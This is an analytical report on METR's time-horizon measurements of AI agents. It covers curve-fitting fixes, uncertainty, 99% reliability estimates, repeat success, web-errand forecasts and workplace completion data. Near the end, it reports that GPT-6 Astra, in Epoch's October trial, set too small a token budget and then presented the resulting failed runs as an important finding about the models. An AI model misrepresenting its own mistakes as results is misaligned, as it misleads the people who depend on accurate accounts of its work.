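On March 3, 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its program had been penalizing steep slopes, a common precaution called regularization, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

Only the Opus 4.6 horizon below includes the fix. The others are METR's January estimates, so the corrected values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat lower. GPT-4's may be slightly higher, because the mistake tended to lower the estimates for weak models.

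| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
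| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), which Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote two days after the fix.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, it is more than three times the figure for Opus 4.6. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because METR added much longer tasks between the two measurements, but the new tasks alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

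### Why estimates above 16 hours were unreliable

In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. One problem was that only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people successfully on just five of those 31, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

To find a model's 50% horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and some that it mostly fails. METR was running out of tasks that the best models mostly fail. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The confidence interval for its horizon runs from about the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 66 hours, which is more than twice the length of the longest task. The data therefore didn't show whether Opus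 4.6 was barely better than Opus 4.5 or many times better, and Cotra doesn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on very short ones can change the estimate. METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few careless mistakes there make the fitted curve much shallower. A shallower curve predicts more successes on long tasks, where there are hardly any results to correct it.

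Adding longer tasks helps with this, but Cotra wonders whether the time horizon is still a meaningful concept once tasks take weeks. A month-long software project is much easier to divide among several people than debugging one failing test, and a team would usually finish the project faster than one person. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, and many long projects may be more like that set of short problems than they appear.

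If large projects could be split cleanly into 80-hour tasks, an agent that could reliably do such tasks could keep making progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task that requires understanding the whole. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

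### How much the modelling matters

METR has tested how much its results depend on choices that could reasonably have gone another way. These are the effects on the 50% horizon:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Use a different kind of curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5% to 10% for others |
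| Treat every task over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10% to 15% lower for recent models |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | About 36% lower for Opus 4.6, but very uncertain |

The first row is the largest source of uncertainty and the only one that METR's confidence intervals take into account. Most of the others would lower the estimate. When METR adjusted for noise in the human times, several kinds of curve all gave roughly seven to eight hours for Opus 4.6. About eight hours is therefore probably a better estimate than twelve, although the adjustment is crude and one criticism of the human timings would raise the estimate.

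Nearly all of the 40% drop for Opus 4.6 comes from five long research-engineering problems that METR took from a benchmark called RE-Bench. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Such a drop could mean that the developer had trained the model on public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the material. METR thinks the improvement is real and mostly shows how much a few tasks can matter. That seems right, but it also means the 12 hours partly reflect skill at one type of problem.

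METR's formula relies on a task's difficulty rising steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at UC Berkeley, checked this by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and comparing the results with human time. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

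Many errands on the web probably take a person between 2 and 30 minutes. If the same pattern held there, a 25-minute booking would be hardly any harder for an agent than a 5-minute one, and the time a person needs would be a poor predictor of which bookings the agent gets wrong. This inference is tentative, because the flat stretch could be specific to the software tasks that METR happened to pick.

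Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 of their measures, but most of the gain was for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time, and the result looked almost the same as METR's chart. METR's chart therefore seems to rank models and track their progress well, but its conversion of ability into minutes and hours is doubtful.

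### Criticisms of the human timings

The accuracy of that conversion depends on the accuracy of the human times. METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The measured times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the estimated lengths are within a factor of four. A task with an estimated length of eight hours could plausibly take anywhere from two to thirty-two hours.

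The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Noise in the estimates would therefore inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models, which is why METR's adjustment for noise lowers them.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, criticizes METR for treating the human times as exact and ignoring the people who failed. Suppose four experts try a task, and two finish in three hours while two give up after six. METR would record three hours, which seems too short for a task that half of the experts could not finish. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

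ErnestScribbler also tested the effect of all the timings being wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other. This changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Allowing for ordinary uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. The rate at which horizons grow over time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, which could also distort the growth rate. This possible bias remains untested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the necessary data.

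METR had conceded several of these points before ErnestScribbler raised them. In its March note, METR says that its method leaves out failed human attempts, among other things, and that it is least sure about the noise in the task lengths. In partial defense of its estimates, METR found that some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours when it treated every longer task as taking only eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't explain the high figures. METR also thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the timings.

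This method is fairly convincing for comparing models, because every model is measured on the same tasks and against the same human times. It is less convincing as evidence that a particular model can do 12 hours' worth of work. A margin of a factor of two in either direction seems reasonable for that kind of estimate, with a wider margin for models whose time horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

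### Common misreadings

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how hard a task is by how long it would take a person, though people often think they mean that an agent can work alone for 12 hours. METR says that when agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they look up less and can often write code in one go. Agents are also sometimes slower. For example, an agent that keeps clicking the same broken menu could run all night on a task that takes a person five minutes.

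An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can replace someone who works an eight-hour day. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite right answer, and few involve dealing with other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests checked it.

Evidence from real workplaces supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, on actual work tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for matching models, and finds the METR-style ones 33 and 41 times as long. The exact ratios are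 uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a different index of AI ability. But even if the true ratio were only 10, a horizon should not be read as the amount of a job that a model can take over.

The human times are also for someone new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. A person who already knew the code might need much less time. For a web errand such as booking a family's travel, the equivalent would be a temp who has to look up everyone's passport details, rather than an assistant who has booked the family's trips for years. A model that matches the temp could still be slower or worse than the assistant.

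A model succeeds about half the time on average at its 50% time horizon, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the first suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, while a version of METR's curve with independent attempts would give only about 60%. When an agent fails at an errand, the same agent is therefore less likely to succeed on another try than its average success rate suggests.

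## From succeeding half the time to succeeding almost always

A 50% horizon gives little idea of whether an agent is reliable enough to spend money. Many people would want it to book the right flight at least 99 times in 100, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon for any model. Estimating one requires an assumption about how failures arise, and for Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable assumptions give estimates from a few seconds to about ten minutes.

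### Thirty steps in a row

In the simplest model, a task succeeds only if every step succeeds, and each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. A task with n steps then succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | Thirty steps | Sixty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 5% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |
| 99.97% | 99% | 98% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would therefore fail at the thirty-step flight booking about one time in four. To complete the booking 99% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in every 3,000 steps.

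This is too pessimistic if the agent can recover from its mistakes. A wrong date at step 7 ruins the booking only if it is still wrong when the agent pays at step 29. If the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes four out of five mistakes in time, only 0.2% of steps leave a lasting mistake, and the success rate over thirty steps rises from 74% to 94%. Web agents may not fix that many, though. In the tests by Han and by Bai and colleagues, agents often repeated an action that had just failed.

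The calculation also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but real ones tend to cluster. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine sites out of ten, but gets 10% of its steps wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, yet it completes about 90% of thirty-step tasks overall. For someone who shops at the tenth site, it completes only about 4%.

### A half-life for agents

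Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's data, but measured a task by the time a person needs instead of by its steps. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail during each minute of human work. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h,

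success rate = 0.5^(t/h)

Solving this for the length at which the success rate is p gives

horizon = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which is the ratio of ln(0.8), or −0.223, to ln(0.5), or −0.693. Because ln(0.99) is only −0.01005, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon, or about one seventieth of it. The 99.9% horizon is roughly a tenth of the 99% horizon.

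Dividing a task into smaller parts doesn't change its risk of failure. A 60-minute task carries the same risk as six 10-minute tasks that must all succeed, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The calculation with thirty steps uses the same model but measures length in steps instead of minutes. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a half-life of 69 steps. The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice to finish two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

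Ord's curve has one adjustable number and METR's logistic curve has two, but Ord judged that they fitted the March 2025 results about equally well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, reasonably close to the predicted 0.32 given how noisy the estimates are. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

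People's success rates fell more slowly. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual rate was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes. But the data also pooled people of different abilities, and that alone would make the curve fall more slowly, because the successes on long tasks would come mostly from the strongest people.

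*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two kinds of curve on a different set of tasks, Project Euler's mathematical programming puzzles. Both kinds ranked the models in much the same order and gave broadly similar horizons. This is mildly encouraging for Ord's model, but we can infer little from it about 99% reliability, because the curves differ most at the extremes.

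### Ten minutes or nineteen seconds

For an AI model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, Ord's model uses only the 50% horizon and gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. The logistic curve has to pass through both points, which makes it much shallower, and it gives a 99% horizon of about 11 seconds.

METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 are close to that example, at 11 hours 59 minutes and about 70 minutes. They lead to these horizons:

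| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 51 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 49 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds |

GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is reportedly about a work week. Its 99% horizon would be about 35 minutes if its failure rate were constant, or about one minute if its success rate followed a logistic curve as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6.

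Both columns are hard to trust near the bottom. Assuming a constant rate gives an 80% horizon more than three times as long as METR's estimate, so it probably overestimates success on short tasks. All the uncertainty in the 50% horizon also carries over to the other horizons calculated this way. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the 99% horizon could be anywhere from 5 minutes to almost an hour.

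Estimates from the logistic curve are even more sensitive to small changes. Raising the 80% horizon from 60 minutes to 70 raised the 99% horizon from 11 seconds to 19. If Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks were counted as successes, as in METR's check, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes, so a few careless mistakes on easy tasks can change the estimate more than tenfold.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose extra parameter, k, lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a given 50% horizon, a lower k means more successes on very long tasks but more failures on very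 short ones, so an agent doing short errands would be less reliable than Ord's original constant-rate model predicts.

The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well, yet Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The gap is smaller if both curves have to pass through the same 50% and 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is then 7 seconds with the Weibull and 19 seconds with the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but considers all 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

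METR gives similar reasons for not publishing one. METR would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. Even if an agent never failed, it would take about 300 independent tasks to show with 95% confidence that its success rate was above 99%, and METR's suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. The result would also depend much more on the choice of method and on any broken tasks. In a set of 100, a single task with a faulty scoring program could look like a 1% failure rate.

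METR expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates, but this doesn't settle how far behind it is. If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, the lag is about eleven doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the trend when Ord first wrote, that would be roughly four years in the first case and six and a half in the second. Faster progress would shorten both.

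### Tasks that always fail and tasks that sometimes fail

An agent with a 50% success rate might have an even chance on every task, or it might always succeed at half of them and always fail at the rest. GPT-5 was in between. METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the others.

The difference matters to anyone who uses an agent more than once. The table is based on the assumption that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing each of the mixed tasks.

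| | Even chance on every task | Thirds, like GPT-5 | Half always succeed, half always fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds once | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds twice in a row | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| Succeeds four times in a row | 6% | 35% | 50% |
| Succeeds eight times in a row | 0.4% | 33% | 50% |
| Succeeds on a second try after failing | 50% | 17% | 0% |

An agent that follows GPT-5's pattern has a five-in-six chance of repeating a task it has completed once, but only a one-in-six chance of completing a task on the next try after failing it once. After a failure, it is therefore usually better to change something, such as the instructions or the site, than to run the agent again. This consistency would help with a weekly grocery order, but it may not carry over from METR's tasks, which stay the same, to shops, which change their pages.

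An agent's repeat reliability is its chance of succeeding every time. The usual measure is pass^k, from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer. Pass^k is the probability that k separate runs of a task all succeed, averaged over all the tasks. Another measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It rises with k while pass^k falls, so an agent can score very well on one and poorly on the other. Pass^k is much more relevant to buying a ticket, because getting it right on the third attempt doesn't undo two wrong purchases.

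Researchers can estimate pass^k from one set of runs of each task by taking every possible group of k runs and calculating the share in which all k succeeded. Suppose an agent succeeds in six out of eight runs, a 75% success rate. There are 28 possible pairs of runs, and both runs succeeded in 15 of them, so pass^2 is 54%. There are 70 possible groups of four, and all four runs succeeded in 15 of them, so the agent's estimated chance of getting four orders in a row right, pass^4, is only 21%.

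Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Merlet Echavarría (2026) analyzed METR's data using pass^4, which requires an agent to succeed four times in a row. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of doing this is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for a single success. A 12-hour horizon would fall to about five hours.

This penalty is smaller than one might expect because an agent's runs on the same task tend to agree. If the runs were independent and every task of a given length were equally hard, the agent would need an 84% success rate on a single run to have a 50% chance of four in a row. The logistic curve for Opus 4.6 reaches 84% at about 44 minutes, not five hours. Nguyen and Fithian account for this agreement by giving extra runs of the same task less weight in their model. A tester learns much less from eight runs of one booking than from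 one run each of eight different bookings.

### Whether agents fail more as a task goes on

Ord now thinks that failure rates fall during a task, though Zhao shows that METR's curves can't establish this. If they do fall, an agent that has got through the search and the passenger form is less likely to fail at the payment page, which would favor giving agents longer errands.

The problem again comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. Even if each task has its own constant failure rate, agents will rarely finish long, hard tasks, so nearly all their successes on long tasks will be on easy ones. The overall success rate then falls more and more slowly with length, as it would if agents became less likely to fail as a task went on. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that mixing tasks with different constant failure rates can produce any logistic curve with a β of 1 or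 less, including the one for Opus 4.6, and that the same curve can arise even if the failure rate rises during each task.

Repeated runs can help separate these cases. If failure rates were constant, four successful runs of a one-hour task would be as likely as one successful run of a comparable four-hour task. Requiring four successes in a row would therefore make the horizon four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría's figure is only 2.3 to 2.4 times, so making a task four times longer lowers the chance of success more than requiring four successful runs does. Either the failure rate rises as the agent works, or longer tasks are harder from the first step.

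Zhao analyzed METR's data and found no clear evidence, in any version of the main test, that failure rates fall. Zhao found some evidence that they rise for the five strongest models tested on METR's first suite. On the second suite, the evidence of a rise disappeared for all ten strongest models when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people successfully. The evidence of a rise is probably too weak to rely on.

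Zhao then tested directly whether longer tasks are harder from the start. Each task was a chain of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result and a program could check every step. Qwen3-8B, a small, openly available model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps. It got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when 24 more followed. The drop was larger for a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was about 32 percentage points lower in 96-step tasks than in 48-step tasks.

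So an agent's per-step success rate depends on the length of the task, whereas the p^n calculation assumes it is constant. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right on a ten-step task could well do worse on the first ten steps of a sixty-step one. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half.

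Accuracy also fell on separate calculations, though by less. Qwen3-8B was almost perfect on 24 unrelated sums, but its success rate on the same sums fell by nearly four percentage points when the prompt contained 48. Someone with ten things to buy might therefore do better to give the agent one at a time. But these were small models doing arithmetic, and the effect could be much smaller for a leading model browsing the web.

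Zhao also had Qwen3-8B do the second half of the long chain as a new task, starting from the correct halfway value. Its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. For a flight booking, the equivalent would be to stop the agent once it has chosen a fare, check the date, bags and price, and start a fresh run for the passenger form. The check is essential because a fresh run that starts from the wrong fare will complete the wrong booking just as smoothly. Zhao likewise notes that restarting the calculations helps only if someone or something has verified the halfway result.

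### What a buyer needs to know

Most importantly, a 50% horizon leaves out how the agent fails. METR counts an attempt as a failure whether the agent gave up or delivered something wrong. Suppose one agent completes 50 of 100 errands and gives up on the rest, while another completes 95 and buys the wrong thing five times. The second has a far higher success rate, but many people would rather give the first one their card. A buyer would want to know separately how often an agent buys the wrong thing and how often it doesn't finish, and whether it reports its failures honestly.

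The chance of seeing at least one failure grows with the number of purchases. At a 99% success rate, someone who has an agent buy something every week has a 41% chance of at least one failure in a year, if failures are independent. If failures cluster at particular shops, someone who always uses the same few shops may see none or the same one repeatedly. That person can't predict which from an average over many people's errands.

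A trial on the buyer's own errands would be more informative, and it costs little if the agent stops before the payment page. But a short trial can rule out only quite bad agents. If the agent completes twenty different errands without a mistake, the buyer can be 95% confident that its success rate on errands of that kind is above 86%, which still allows a failure on one errand in eight.

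## Whether longer horizons carry over to errands on the web

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. When METR extended its measurements to other fields in 2025, it found that horizons for using computers and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software but growing at a similar rate. A model that could handle an hour and a half of programming could therefore manage only a minute or two of work in a browser. Web agents have improved a lot since then. Their horizon on tests is now probably between a few minutes and an hour, and data from real workplaces suggest it is shorter on real errands.

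### Horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses published scores on nine existing benchmarks. For each model, METR estimated the horizon that best explains its score, given how long the tasks take people.

In early 2025, agents had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, math contests and science questions, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on METR's two tests of computer use, WebArena and OSWorld, the second of which has the agent operate a desktop computer. If the software horizon is taken as 100 minutes, that is 1 to 2.5 minutes. METR put computer use about two years behind the other fields.

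Inaccurate clicks may explain some of this gap. They were involved in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld. But METR doubted that they explained the low scores on WebArena, where agents could read the page's structure instead of working from a screenshot.

These horizons are also much less certain than the ones for software. METR had only overall scores for WebArena and OSWorld, so it couldn't measure how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It assumed the average slope from its software tasks, at which each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and listed checking this as future work. That slope (a β of about 0.87 in the horizon formula) is steeper than the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Longer web tasks are plausibly harder, since the web agent ACT-2 did much worse on the longest tasks in Online-Mind2Web than on the whole test. But the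 assumed slope could still be far off, because the link between length and difficulty varies between fields. For example, models did almost as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones.

Price can also be a poor guide to difficulty. METR found no significant relationship between the fee for a freelance programming job and whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it. If shopping is similar, a $900 flight is no harder to book than a $90 one, and an agent's time horizon doesn't indicate how much money it can safely handle.

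METR had real-world data for only one field, driving, where it used records of how far Tesla's software drove before a person took over. Driving improved more slowly than any other field, with a doubling time of about 20 months. One company's cars are limited evidence, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. Still, METR expects benchmarks in every field to be easier than the real work, partly because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on.

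### How fast horizons are growing

METR's estimates of the doubling time have become shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR compared that trend with the one on version 1.1 of its suite:

| Suite | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
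|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| First | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| First | 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Version 1.1 | 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Version 1.1 | 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The starting year affects the doubling time more than the task suite does. Progress sped up around 2024, so leaving out the early models shortens the doubling time. The new tasks also shortened it by lowering the estimates for GPT-4 and raising those for recent models. The 95% confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. The 89-day figure covers less time and fewer models, so it is probably less reliable.

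*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on these results, puts the recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. METR's own estimates fit this well, rising from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, even with much longer tasks in the suite.

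The same commentary predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Companies could increase their spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the budget itself.

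That argument seems sound, but forecasts of a slowdown have been poor so far. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, when Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, Cotra considered this prediction much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra has since reportedly reached about a work week.

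### A web horizon one year ahead

METR's web estimates describe models from March 2025, so a forecast for the web must first update them to a current horizon. That horizon is now 8 to 20 minutes if it has doubled every seven months since then, or one to two and a half hours if it has doubled every 3.6 months.

METR's method can be used to make a rough estimate of the horizon from recent web scores. The best agent on WebArena completes 75.7% of the tasks, which implies a horizon 3.7 times as long as a typical task, given the slope METR assumed. OSWorld's tasks took people a median of about 112 seconds, according to Epoch AI. If WebArena's tasks take one to two minutes, the horizon is about 4 to 7 minutes. It could be longer, because people fail more than a fifth of WebArena's tasks, and if many of those are faulty, an agent can't score much higher.

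Other tests imply very different horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 33.3% on ClawBench, which implies a horizon of only about two to four and a half minutes if those errands take a person five to ten. But ClawBench counts blocked visits as failures, and Sonnet 4.6 is no longer a leading model. Handoff's 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web implies a horizon of about 75 to 150 minutes if its tasks take one to two minutes. That is close to the fast estimate above, but it is hard to trust because METR warns that the method can produce large errors when the horizon is far from the length of the test's tasks.

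Ten minutes is a reasonable middle value, a little above the WebArena estimate and within the slow estimate from 2025. The table also shows what happens if the true figure is much lower or higher.

| 50% horizon on the web in December 2026 | December 2027, doubling every 7 months | December 2027, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 33 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
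| 1 hour | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 hours |

This forecast depends on several assumptions:

- Web horizons grow as fast as software horizons. METR found this up to early 2025, but it had few tests and didn't know whether computer use would catch up or stagnate. If web errands improved only as fast as Tesla's driving, ten minutes would become 15.
- The growth rate stays the same for the whole year.
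- Longer errands are harder, and by about as much as longer software tasks are. Nguyen and Fithian found that software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty. If this is also true of errands, the web horizon could rise quickly to 30 minutes and then slow down.
- The tests resemble real errands. The middle row relies heavily on WebArena, which uses copied sites.
- Shops neither block agents much more than they do now nor become much easier for them to use.

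Uncertainty about the starting point affects the forecast more than uncertainty about the doubling time. Raising the starting point from 3 minutes to an hour multiplies the forecast by 20, while switching from the slow doubling rate to the fast one multiplies it by 3.

Even in the fast case, agents would still fail at many bookings. An agent with a horizon of ten minutes completes half of the bookings that take a person ten minutes. With the slope METR assumed, agents a year later would complete about 74% of them in the slow case and 88% in the fast one. Reaching 99% on the same curve would require the horizon to double nearly eight times, which would take more than two years at the fast rate.

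### What agents complete at work

Companies have recently begun to publish how often agents finish the work that staff give them, which is better evidence about real tasks than any benchmark. The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The last two rows of this table are estimates, which come from fitting a logistic curve to each month's pair of success rates and treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

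| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is between the slow and fast rates. The 80% horizon hardly changed, because success rose most on the longest tasks and the fitted curve became shallower. The 80% figures are weak evidence, because a curve based on two points can't be trusted far below two hours. Still, they suggest that an agent can get much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones such as errands.

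Some of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers delegated. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and The Rundown AI notes that staff may have become better at choosing them. The average also combines types of work with very different success rates. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

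When agents finish long tasks, they often have help from people. An earlier OpenAI report from September 2026, also called *Research acceleration*, found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. If most of those were failures, the true success rates would be lower than reported.

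Researchers find agents useful anyway. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of them in October at $2,400 a day. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work, because the researcher can throw away a failed experiment and start again. It would be much less useful to a shopper if it bought the wrong ticket half the time.

Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or revised all of this work. In November, Hong found that newer models also fell short.

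In the October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The same kind of mistake would be especially worrying in a purchase. For example, an agent shopping for flights could set a filter wrongly and report that no nonstop flights exist.

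Epoch removed a basic charting task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the results probably make the models look slightly worse than they are. Still, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required judgment, and METR found a similar pattern in its November update. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and math, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use when success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

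### Naam's comparison and the objections to it

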